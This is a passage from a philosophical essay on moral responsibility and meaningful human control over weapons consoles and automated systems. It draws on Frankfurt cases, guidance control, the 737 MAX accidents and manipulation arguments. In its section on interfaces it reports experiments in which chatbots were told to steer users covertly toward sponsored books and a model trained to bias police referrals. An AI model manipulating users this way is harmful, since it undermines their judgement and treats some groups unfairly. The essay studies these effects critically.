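Van Inwagen accepted the objection and revised his definition. He now calls a truth untouchable if nobody has ever been able to act in such a way that it might then have been false. Since the coin might have landed heads if its owner had tossed it, "the coin does not land heads" is not untouchable, and the counterexample fails. Van Inwagen says he is less sure of the revised rule than he once was of the original. Hausmann is more confident and argues that the revised rule follows from the standard logic of statements about what would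 or might have happened.

*Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) also challenges the counterexample, arguing that it works only on one reading of "no choice about", and only if there can be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. If the coin would have landed heads, its owner could have made it land heads by tossing it, although she could not have known this.

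If the repaired argument is valid, people who think we could have a choice in a deterministic world must reject a premise. If determinism is true and the operator had rejected the recommendation, some law or some earlier event would have had to be slightly different. David Lewis rejected a premise by distinguishing two abilities. He accepted that the operator could have done something such that a law would have been broken, but not that she could have broken a law herself. The law would have been broken shortly before she moved her finger. Incompatibilists reply that an ability she could use only in a world with a different past or different laws is not one she has in this world. Hausmann's proof doesn't settle this dispute, because it shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises.

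Whoever is right, the argument is the same for every operator. All seven steps work equally well if P is "the signalman pulls the lever".

### A case without alternatives

For a long time, both sides accepted the principle of alternative possibilities and disagreed about what "could have done otherwise" means. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that the principle is false.

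Frankfurt begins with a case in which Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear alone, he is not responsible for the act. But if he acts only on his earlier decision, he is as responsible as he would have been without the threat, even though the threat would have been enough to make him do it.

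One could object that Jones was still free to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing and watches him decide. If Black saw that Jones was about to decide against it, Black would force him to do it, perhaps by hypnosis or manipulating his brain. Jones decides on his own to do it, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks he is fully responsible, because the lack of an alternative played no part in leading him to act.

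Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he chooses one option and never before he chooses the other. Critics reply that Jones then has a small alternative, which they call a "flicker of freedom", since he could have shown the other sign. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* gives Frankfurt's answer that such a sign is at most a precursor of a decision, while people are responsible for what they decide and do. That seems right about twitches, since nobody would praise or blame Jones for one.

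Other critics, including Carl Ginet, object that the story assumes determinism. If the twitch guarantees the decision, an incompatibilist has no reason to agree that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones might twitch and still decide the other way.

In *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, Cova and Naar discuss a later case, from Derk Pereboom, that partly answers this objection. Connie could not vote Democratic without first thinking deeply about a certain policy. If she did, a neuroscientist would use a chip in her brain to make her vote Republican. She doesn't think about it, and votes Republican unaided. The neuroscientist doesn't need to predict her vote, because he can wait to see whether she thinks about the policy. The case doesn't require determinism either. Connie could have thought about the policy, but doing so would not in itself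 have been voting differently.

The console with the disconnected reject button resembles a Frankfurt case, except that its operator has a much larger alternative than a twitch. She can decide against the launch and press "reject". The missile would still launch, but an inquiry would treat her very differently from a colleague who approved. If she approves, her approval launches the missile in the normal way, and she cannot excuse herself on later learning that rejecting would not have stopped it.

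### Guidance control and regulative control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used cases like Frankfurt's to distinguish two kinds of control. In one such case, Sally is having a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. She steers right and the car goes right. If she had steered left, the instructor would have taken over and made the car go right. Sally has guidance control of the car, but she lacks regulative control, which includes the power to make it go somewhere else. In their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza argue that responsibility requires only guidance control.

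A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that leads to it is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A "mechanism" is the way a person comes to act, such as deliberation, habit or panic. It is hard to establish that the mechanism is her own when someone has manipulated her. To test whether it is responsive to reasons, we keep the mechanism the same, imagine that the reasons were different, and work out what she would do.

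Fischer and Ravizza divide responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them. A moderately responsive mechanism is regularly receptive, meaning that the person recognises reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that others can understand. It needs much less reactivity: in at least one possible situation, the person would have a sufficient reason to do otherwise and would act on it. A stricter requirement would excuse weak-willed people, who know what they should do and fail to do it.

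Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their theory of meaningful human control on this account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They explain that the agent need not be able to bring about the imagined situations, which only reveal a disposition of the actual mechanism. A glass packed in foam is still fragile even if nothing can break it there. Jones passes the test because his own deliberation would respond to different reasons if Black did not interfere.

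Alfred Mele objected that the right response in one situation is not enough. His example was an agoraphobic man who would not leave his house for his daughter's wedding but would leave if the house caught fire. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set a stricter test than Fischer and Ravizza, requiring the right response in "a sufficiently broad range of circumstances". Operators need the stricter test because someone who clears prompts without reading them would probably stop if the console caught fire, but that is no evidence that she would spare an airliner.

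An operator who has approved 200 recommendations and never rejected one may still have had guidance control over her approvals. She had it if she would have noticed the words "ambulance flight" on the next track and rejected it. If she would have approved that track out of habit, she lacked guidance control, and any responsibility she has must come from something earlier, such as letting the habit form.

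### Envelope protection and the Boeing 737 MAX

Some aircraft have a system that works rather like Sally's driving instructor. On the Airbus A320 and its successors, computers normally keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely. Even if a pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers stop the nose from rising far enough to stall the wings. This envelope protection does nothing as long as she stays within the limits. If she keeps a safe speed by her own judgement, she is in the same position as Jones, because she could not have stalled the aircraft but still deserves the credit for flying it well.

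Losing an alternative can be useful. In 2009, an airliner landed on the Hudson River after birds disabled its engines. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2010 that the aircraft's flight-envelope protection allowed the captain to pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. On the Boeing 777, by contrast, a pilot can exceed the limits by using more force. Both designs leave guidance control intact in ordinary flight, but Boeing's also preserves regulative control at the limits.

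The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Boeing meant MCAS to act only in unusual conditions. But it relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, although the pilots had not exceeded any limit. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

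Cova and Naar compare two cases in which a neuroscientist can use a chip to make Connie vote Republican. She has guidance control over her vote if the chip stays idle, but not if the neuroscientist uses it. Envelope protection in ordinary flight resembles the idle chip, but on the accident flights MCAS was moving the aircraft against the pilots' efforts.

The difference depends on the sensor readings as well as on the design, because an envelope protection system acts when its computer registers that the pilot has exceeded a limit, even if the pilot has not. In 2008, false sensor data triggered the envelope protection of a Qantas Airbus A330 over the Indian Ocean. The aircraft pitched down twice, injuring more than 100 people, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 report.

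The problem with MCAS was that the pilots could not stop it in time when it pushed the nose down, not that its behavior was repeatable. The same false reading would have led to the same push on any flight, which made the fault easier to trace and correct.

The pilots did have a veto over MCAS. Switches on the control column interrupted it and moved the tail back, and a pair of cut-out switches disconnected the electric motor that moved the tail. Indonesian investigators reported in 2019 that the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had met the same fault, used the cut-out switches and landed safely. The pilots on the next flight countered MCAS more than 20 times but never used the cut-out switches. The aircraft's manuals did not describe MCAS, and the pilots were dealing with several other warnings.

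The Ethiopian crew had more information, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first accident. They used the cut-out switches, which left only the hand wheel for moving the tail. By then the tail was so far out of position, and the aircraft flying so fast, that they could not move it by hand. Later the electric motor was working again, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report of 2022. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had played a part, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in force at the time. The two agencies in effect disagreed about whether the pilots could have done otherwise.

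Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted push and correct it within seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests left out the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. A US House of Representatives committee report (2020) describes a 2012 test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

### When a veto comes too late

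The Lion Air pilots were able to move the cut-out switches, and moving them early enough would have worked. It is less clear that they were able to veto MCAS, because they did not know what was pushing the nose down. Similarly, someone who doesn't know the combination to a safe can turn the dial to the right numbers, but we would not normally say that she can open the safe.

The same is true of the console operator if she has only one second. She can press "reject", so the launch is not inevitable. But she cannot find out in a second whether the aircraft is an airliner, so she cannot reject the launch for that reason. She can decide whether the missile flies, but she cannot use her veto to separate good launches from bad. She could still adopt a policy of rejecting every launch, and perhaps she should if she knows that the labels are unreliable.

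If the prompt appears a tenth of a second before launch, the operator has no usable veto, though she may be well trained and quick and would use one well on another console. In *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*, Cova gives the example of a cup enchanted never to break, which is still fragile but has lost every possibility of breaking. Likewise, the operator keeps her ability to veto the launch but has lost the possibility of using it. Whether she failed to prevent the launch depends on whether she had that possibility.

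Cova is replying to Neil Levy, who thinks Frankfurt's cases prove less than they seem to. Levy's *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* introduces people who stand ready to help someone act, as Black stands ready to interfere. In his main example, Jillian sees a child drowning. She swims well but has a phobia of deep water, and on her own she would panic if she tried to reach the child, though she wrongly believes she could manage it. Without her knowledge, a surgeon has implanted a chip that would calm her if she decided to go. She doesn't try, and the child drowns. Levy holds that she is responsible for failing to save the child, and that she would not have been responsible without the surgeon. The surgeon never intervened, so his readiness alone seems to have given her a capacity. But if a helper on standby can add a capacity, Black's readiness might take one away, and we can't assume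 that Jones still has what responsibility requires. Levy suspects that people ignore Black because they wrongly think the mind is wholly inside the head.

Cova answers that the surgeon changes what Jillian failed to do. Without him, trying would not have saved the child, so she fails only to try. With him, she also fails to save the child. Jones's case differs because he acts, and what he did depends on what actually happened. Cova adds that Jillian could already respond to reasons in the rest of her life, and that her phobia merely blocked this capacity in deep water. He also argues that Frankfurt does not need to compare Jones with a man Black is not watching, because people judge Jones responsible as soon as they hear the story.

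Levy replied that this immediate judgement might rest on the same mistaken picture of the mind. Cova and Naar responded by distinguishing capacities that responsibility always requires, such as responding to reasons, from those it requires only in certain circumstances, such as being able to save a particular child. In their view, Black deprives Jones only of the second kind.

Cova's point about failures to act matters most for operators. An operator who approves a launch at a console that waits for approval is in a position like Jones's, and she can be responsible for the launch even if it would have happened anyway. If the console launches by default, an operator who lets the clock run out fails to act, and she is responsible for failing to prevent the launch only if she could have prevented it. If the reject button is disconnected, an operator who wanted the missile to fly may deserve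 blame for not trying to stop it, but not for failing to stop it. An argument that responsibility needs no alternatives therefore gives little support to blaming an operator whose veto is useless.

Levy is right that a device can affect what a person can do without ever being used. Suppose the countdown would pause as soon as the operator's hand approached the reject button. Even if she never reaches for it, she has more time to decide than the clock shows, though she can only plan around the pause if she knows about it.

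### What an incompatibilist could accept

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven prefer Fischer and Ravizza's account partly because they think its rivals are less suited to machines. Libertarians hold that people have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe them as believing in a special human power to escape causal influences. Compatibilists think people could be responsible in a deterministic world without such a power, so they can deny that delegating a decision to a machine always removes human responsibility. Free-will sceptics think nobody is ever morally responsible, which would include operators. Earlier compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume thought an agent was responsible for an action if it came from the agent's own desires, but some actions of people with serious mental disorders would also pass that test.

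The comparison with libertarians is unfair to them. Many think that free choices have causes, and deny only that those causes determine the choice. They also need not say that every responsible act is undetermined when it happens. Robert Kane, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list among the libertarians, requires undetermined choices only at certain points in a person's life. Those choices can make her responsible for later acts, even if her character by then determines what she does.

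A libertarian can treat delegation in the same way. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but he is responsible for the crash if he freely chose to drink knowing he would drive. A commander who freely deploys a weapon, knowing what it might do, can be responsible for its later actions even if a program determines each of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rely on this idea in their tracing condition. They quote Manuel Vargas's remark that almost everyone in the free-will debate appeals to tracing "with equal enthusiasm".

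They also discuss a pilot with a collision-avoidance system that steers the aircraft away from others nearby. He can override it, but in a split-second emergency he is normally supposed to let it act. On van den Hoven's view, the pilot should check beforehand that the system will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible when the system later causes a collision he can't prevent. A libertarian could agree, provided that the pilot's failure to check was free. If the pilot had no real chance to check, or no reason to suspect a fault, no earlier choice makes him responsible for the collision, and the compatibilist would agree.

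Incompatibilists don't have to defend the principle of alternative possibilities. In "Responsibility and Control" (1982), Fischer showed how an incompatibilist could agree with Frankfurt and still say that determinism threatens responsibility, because the ultimate sources of our actions would lie outside us whether or not we had alternatives.

Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from random outcomes that nobody would call free. If engineers added a random-number generator that cancelled one launch in ten, the outcome would be less settled in advance, but nobody would have more control over it. Libertarians therefore have to explain what a free choice has besides being undetermined. They would have to explain this for the signalman too, so the problem of chance gives no special reason to reject their view when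 a machine is involved.

Some sceptics can also use the idea of guidance control. Pereboom denies that anyone fundamentally deserves blame, but he still wants to prevent harm and correct wrongdoing, and for those purposes it matters whether an operator responds to reasons. People can recognise this difference between operators whatever they think about free will, which is a better argument for the account than the supposed weakness of its rivals.

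### The freedom not to fire

Alternatives can also matter for reasons unrelated to blame. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, even assuming they would obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Those laws permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but do not require it, so a soldier is free to hold her fire. A machine that attacks every lawful target would use all the force the law allows.

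Shany and Shereshevsky take an example from Michael Walzer, who quotes George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers, although the law would have allowed him to. Shany and Shereshevsky see the possibility of such a choice as part of human dignity, both for the person holding the weapon and for the person it is aimed at. They think even a whim can spare someone, and they emphasize choice because an argument from compassion also has to account for soldiers' anger and cruelty.

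They warn that autonomous weapons would produce a "sense of determinism", but their concern is closer to inevitability. Even if determinism is true and the past fixed Orwell's decision to hold his fire, the man's life still depended on that decision. Randomness would not address their concern, because a weapon that spared one target in ten at random would leave the outcome open without anyone choosing to spare a target. Someone who can still stop the attack needs to be in a position to notice the trousers and care about them.

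Frankfurt's argument doesn't count against this. Suppose Orwell had fired for his own reasons, and a second gunman would have killed the man if he hadn't. Orwell would be responsible for the killing, but the man would have had no chance of mercy. Guidance control may be enough to make a soldier responsible, but the person he is aiming at also needs someone to have regulative control.

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that autonomous weapons might reduce suffering enough to outweigh the value of choice. They also accept that their argument would weaken if machines learned to show restraint where the law allows force, though they see few signs that states plan to build such machines. A commander could already program some restraint, for example by forbidding attacks on sleeping soldiers, but only for situations she had thought of, and hardly anyone would have anticipated the case of the trousers.

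Under one definition, a weapon is under meaningful human control if an operator can intervene in the targeting decision during the attack, so a working veto would qualify. But Orwell could see that the man he was about to shoot was holding up his trousers, whereas a console operator would see only a symbol, a score and the word "hostile".

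## When the interface shapes the operator's reasons

The console operator knows the aircraft only through her screen, so the screen's designers chose much of the information she reasons with. They decided that a track would carry the word "hostile" and a score, and which responses would appear beside it. Psychologists and economists call such an arrangement of options and information choice architecture. A diner who orders from a menu still chooses her own dinner, even though someone else wrote the menu. *Who Holds the Reins?*, a Stanford FSI essay on AI in warfare, therefore goes too far when it says that "Losing control over choice architecture means losing control over reasoning itself." But some displays do seem to take a decision away from the person making it, and it is hard to say which ones.

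### The ownership condition

Guidance control requires the mechanism behind a decision to be the agent's own, and Fischer and Ravizza hold that she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present this ownership condition, it has three parts:

- She sees that her decisions have certain effects in the world.
- She sees that other people may react to her morally, for instance with blame, because of how she affects the world.
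- Both of these views rest on her evidence in an appropriate way.

Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets the condition. She knows the method is random, so she has to accept that others will hold her accountable for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast her with victims of brainwashing, indoctrination, subliminal persuasion and "strong nudging". A brainwashed person may weigh reasons and adjust to them quite well, but she fails the condition because she has grounds not to regard the mechanism as hers.

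An operator who has decided to approve whatever the machine recommends is like the person with the coin, provided she knows how little she understands about the machine. But suppose the software marks more tracks hostile towards the end of the month, when the missiles are close to their expiry date, while she believes the label reflects only the radar data. Then it is as if someone had swapped her coin for one with two heads, because the machine is not using the method she took responsibility for.

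It seems better to say that the mechanism is still the operator's own deliberation, and that the software only supplied a false premise. A pharmacist who hands over the wrong pills because somebody switched the labels still decided to hand over that bottle, but her ignorance excuses her. The same excuse covers an operator whose display shows something false that she had no reason to doubt. The ownership condition matters more when a display changes how she weighs what she knows, by frightening her, hurrying her or training her to press before she reads.

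### Plum and the neuroscientists

Some philosophers doubt that any condition of this kind can separate a manipulated decision from an ordinary one, and they argue from this doubt to incompatibilism. Michael McKenna, a compatibilist, sets out the general form of their argument in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*. The argument starts from the conditions compatibilists consider sufficient for acting freely, such as responding to reasons and having no irresistible desire.

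1. If other people manipulate someone into a decision that meets all these conditions, he is not morally responsible for it.
2. He does not differ in any relevant respect from an ordinary person whose decision meets the same conditions and follows from the past and the laws of nature.
3. So if determinism is true, the ordinary person is not morally responsible either.

Derk Pereboom supports both premises with four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons, and his decision meets the compatibilists' conditions.

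| Case | What leads to Plum's decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates, which makes his reasoning more selfish |
| 2 | Neuroscientists created him and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time |
| 3 | His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to prevent it |
| 4 | He had a normal upbringing, and determinism is true |

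Pereboom expects us to judge that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He argues that no step from one case to the next introduces a relevant difference, and concludes that Plum is also not responsible in the last case, where he is like anyone else in a deterministic world.

In an earlier version of Case 1, the neuroscientists produced all of Plum's mental states from moment to moment. Critics including Fischer and Alfred Mele objected that this bypassed his agency altogether. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom therefore has the neuroscientists press the button only once, to strengthen a tendency that Plum already has. They add 15 units of egoism, exactly enough to guarantee that he kills White. If Plum had just learned of an unexpectedly large pay rise, the killing would have required 16 units, so he would have spared White. His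 reasoning therefore still responds to his circumstances, although the neuroscientists know what he will do in his actual situation.

McKenna's hard-line reply is that even in Case 1, it is not clear that Plum lacks responsibility. He starts from the other end of the series of cases, with a Plum who had a normal childhood and can feel remorse, gratitude and resentment. Whether determinism would excuse this Plum is the question in dispute, so both sides should begin by treating it as open. If the cases do not differ in any relevant way, the question should remain open in Case 1, when the neuroscientists press their button. McKenna concludes only that Plum might be responsible.

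Soft-line replies accept that Plum isn't responsible in at least one case of manipulation, and look for a difference between him and ordinary people. Mele and Ishtiyaque Haji find it in his history, because a man programmed by others did not acquire his way of reasoning as people normally do. Fischer thinks someone can be responsible even if a designer fixed his character at the start of his life. He treats the button differently because it interferes with Plum directly and so prevents the mechanism behind his actions from being his own. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) goes further, arguing that direct manipulation threatens a person's capacity to act intentionally at all.

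Pereboom replies to Fischer that people tend to behave badly after disappointing news, and that a bad smell can make them judge others more harshly, yet nobody thinks they have stopped owning their reasoning. If one press of a button removes ownership, the smell should too. McKenna instead worries that an opponent can usually repair the example to avoid a soft-line reply, because the neuroscientists could in principle reproduce whatever history the compatibilist requires.

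Pereboom's comparison with everyday influences is persuasive, but awkward for operators. If a judgement influenced by a bad smell is still the judge's own, then so is an operator's decision when a flashing red border makes the operator a little more fearful. However, nobody released the smell to change the verdict, whereas the neuroscientists influenced Plum deliberately. This may explain some of our reluctance to blame Plum, because they are such obvious people to blame instead. But we can blame them without excusing him, since two people can each be fully responsible for one killing. A hard-liner could likewise hold both the operator and the designer responsible if the designer made the border flash to get more approvals. The remaining dispute is about whether determinism excuses everyone, which doesn't depend on the interface.

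### Four things a display can do

A display can inform the operator, frame what she knows, narrow her options or bypass her deliberation. In the following versions of the console case, only the display changes.

Suppose the designers add a line stating that the aircraft is descending towards the operator's base and sending no identification signal. If this is true, it bears on whether the aircraft is hostile, and a decision based on it depends more closely on the facts than one based on the label alone. The designers have informed her, which strengthens her claim to be the author of what follows. Getting her reasons from a machine doesn't make her any less the author, just as someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast still makes up her own mind.

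Suppose the screen shows "8 in 100 tracks like this are not hostile" instead of "92 per cent hostile". If the score matches the machine's record, the two statements are equivalent. If an operator would fire under one wording and hold under the other, whether people die depends on the wording. But designers have to choose some wording, as does anyone who writes a report, so if framing alone took away ownership of a decision, nobody would own a decision made from a written report. Designers can reduce the influence of the wording by showing both figures.

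An interface can narrow the operator's options. Suppose the screen offers three responses: one missile now, two missiles now, or one missile in four seconds. The option to hold fire and request identification is in a submenu the operator has never opened. Her choice of one missile over two is free and her own, but it is much less clear that she chose to fire rather than wait.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a harsher case of narrowing, taken from Bernard Williams. A captain orders Jim to select one prisoner to be shot, and will have all of them shot if Jim refuses. Frances Kamm traces responsibility for the death to the captain, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the "choice architect". Jim at least knows that someone has removed the decent options, while the operator may believe that she has considered everything.

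An interface might come to bypass the operator's reasons gradually. Suppose that all week a green light has come on just before each prompt, and the operator has approved every one. By now she presses when she sees the light, before the text appears. The light triggers her movement without giving her a reason to fire. If she is responsible for letting the habit form, designers who knew what the light would do share that responsibility.

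A siren that frightens her is harder to classify. She still deliberates, as Plum does, but fear makes her give the threat more weight than she otherwise would. One way to judge such cases is by how far she still responds to reasons. If she would spare an ambulance flight even with the siren sounding, the decision is hers, though somebody has influenced it. If nothing on the screen could stop her once the siren starts, the siren has the same effect as the green light. On this view, ownership of a decision comes in degrees, which fits operators better than a sharp line between free and manipulated people.

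### Experiments on order, wording and defaults

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which the order of books on a screen mattered much less than how they were described. The researchers asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time.

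| How participants met the sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| At the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| From a chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| From a chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, and so could the small drop that followed the warning and labels. Only 22.3 per cent of the people whom the chatbot openly steered noticed any bias. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but the best predictor of success was giving the other books caveats and short, flat descriptions. This is a correlation, because the researchers let the chatbots choose their own tactics. A weapons display could be slanted in the same way without stating anything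 false, if it set out the evidence for firing in detail and gave "hold fire" one dull line.

In another shopping experiment, reported in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a product's position shifted human choices by a statistically insignificant 4 percentage points, but shifted those of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, by 90. When such a model draws up a shortlist, the order of the products may strongly affect which options a person sees, even if it would hardly affect her own choice.

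The stakes in choosing a book are low, and buyers expect sellers to promote things. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested how wording affects a more serious decision. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of invented calls to a crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

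Some participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to favour calling the police on African-American and Muslim men. One group saw the model's output as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and another saw it as a flag for risk of violence. Under the instructions participants were given, both implied the same action. Recommendations nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would call the police (an odds ratio of 2.82), while flags had no detectable effect (0.87). Clinicians who saw recommendations also had about 1.5 times the odds of calling the police on an African-American man as on a white man. Those who saw flags or no advice showed no reliable difference.

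The recommendation gave participants almost no information beyond the flag, so the added instruction seems to account for most of the effect. Clinicians did give some weight to flags from an unbiased version of the model, which suggests that they weren't simply ignoring flags. The console in the original case combines the label "hostile" with a recommendation to fire. A console that showed only the label would leave the operator to decide whether it justified firing.

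Wording can also affect how people use a machine throughout a task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to play clinicians and sort tissue samples by colour to detect an invented disease. A simulated AI advised the students but repeatedly made the same type of mistake. One group learned beforehand that it was wrong 20 per cent of the time, another that it was correct 80 per cent of the time, and a third learned nothing about its accuracy. The students classified 60 samples with its advice and then 25 alone. Emphasising the errors reduced their tendency to follow wrong suggestions and the bias they carried into the unaided part. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that an earlier study by Kim and Song, which used a survival exercise, found no difference between the two wordings, so the effect may depend on the task.

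The best-known evidence on defaults comes from outside machine advice. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites two such experiments, in which people were more likely to be organ donors, or to use green electricity, if they had to opt out than if they had to opt in. A console that fires unless the operator objects might exploit the same tendency. But it would change more than the display, because her silence would now result in firing.

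Advice doesn't always change people's decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT or another person, and others didn't discuss it at all. In a final sample of 572, neither kind of advice changed what people did with the money. People may be harder to sway about their own money than about an unfamiliar book or an ambiguous emergency call. If so, a new operator with an unfamiliar track is easier to sway than someone deciding what to do with their own money.

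### When person and machine share the same data

*Who Holds the Reins?* also argues that people can plausibly oversee a machine if they keep independent inputs, but that oversight "might be illusory" if they rely on the same inputs as the machine.

An experiment by Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, counts against the general form of this claim. They recruited 1,600 people to fight a simulated wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player chose one burning tile to put out. An AI scored the burning tiles, and the system let the player choose only among those within a certain margin of the best score. The researchers could adjust this margin to allow anything from a single burning tile to all of them.

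With the margin at its best setting, players did about 30 per cent better than people playing without help and 2.3 per cent better than the AI playing alone, measured by how much forest caught fire. The players and the AI worked from the same state of the game, so the players' contribution came from how they interpreted the data. The advantage over the AI is small, though, and the task was a game. The players were also not overseeing the AI, since they could not pick a tile it had excluded. They got better results with fewer options, which is a reason to distinguish good performance from authorship.

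In Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants could see the same tissue samples that the AI was supposedly judging, and the colours made the right answer fairly easy to find. In a later experiment, people warned about AI errors still made more mistakes with the biased AI than people who worked alone. They had all the data they needed to correct the AI, so the additional mistakes came from seeing its answer.

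Whether shared data defeats oversight therefore depends on where the error is. If the radar measures the aircraft's altitude correctly and the software mistakes a climb for a descent, an operator who can see the altitude readings may catch the mistake. If the radar reports the wrong altitude, she and the software will both be misled, and only a second radar or a voice on the radio can reveal the error. The operator in the original console case is worse off than the essay suggests, because her screen shows only the machine's conclusions and none of its inputs.

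### Three tests and their exceptions

We can ask whether the operator would accept an influence if she knew about it. She would probably welcome a reminder to check for civilian flights and resent a light that trained her to press without reading. The question is useful partly because people often don't notice what has influenced them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI gave everyone the same recommendation and evidence but tailored its arguments to some users' circumstances. With tailored arguments, the share of people who reconsidered their decision rose from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent, with no detectable change in how they rated the AI.

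But an influence can cause a person to accept it. Robert Kane's example is *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community that conditions its members from childhood to want only what they can have. They are satisfied with their lives and would presumably approve of the conditioning, but Kane thinks their wills are not their own.

Salvi and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar, and roughly a third kept the book. Among those a chatbot had steered, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points when the researchers revealed which books they had promoted. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. They may be right, but participants were judging their books by descriptions the chatbots had written. For the same reason, it would be better to ask the operator whether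 she wants the siren before her first shift than after a year of hearing it.

Another test is whether the operator has an independent source of information. A pilot in thick cloud fails this test, because she has only her instruments and must trust them over her sense of balance, yet she is still flying the aircraft. Having another source also isn't enough if the machine has influenced it. A machine can influence even the operator's trained judgement. In an earlier study by Vicente and Matute, people who had worked with a biased AI kept repeating its bias when they judged alone. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a related effect with pictures of faces, in which contact with a biased AI made people's judgements more biased.

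Whether the operator can request other options may not show whether her choice is her own. Jim can't request any, but he knows exactly what he is choosing and why, so his selection of a prisoner is his own act even if the captain bears the responsibility for the death. The shoppers could ask the chatbot for more books, but the same chatbot described those too. If the program that recommended firing also writes the case for every alternative, a "more options" button may only give the operator a longer list with the same slant.

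## Whether the system responds to human reasons

A person's reasons can be entirely her own and still not affect what a machine does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore consider whether the operator and the machine together respond to reasons. Their tracking condition requires that the whole system would behave differently if the relevant human reasons or the relevant facts were different.

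### Beyond the single mind

Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control concerns mechanisms inside one person, such as deliberation or habit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by drawing on philosophers who think that a mind can reach beyond the brain. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for this in 1998. In their example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook and looks up an address there when other people would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook serves as his memory and so is part of his mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to weapons and cars. If such a machine is part of the mechanism through which people decide and act, we can test the whole mechanism as Fischer and Ravizza test deliberation, by working out what it would do if the reasons were different.

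The case for counting the console as part of the operator's mind is weak. Otto chose what to write in his notebook, but the operator did not write her software and cannot see how it works. Clark and Chalmers also thought it mattered that Otto trusts his notebook automatically. If the operator trusted her console the same way, the case would be stronger, but she would be much worse at catching its mistakes.

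The theory does not require the machine to be part of a person's mind, only that people and machines produce the outcome together. A ship and its crew, for example, respond to a storm well or badly as a whole. But a mechanism that includes a machine has no single obvious owner. Jones's deliberation belongs only to him, whereas the operator, her commander and the manufacturer's engineers all act through the same console. Anyone who applies the theory therefore has to decide whose reasons the console should respond to.

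### Tracking the facts

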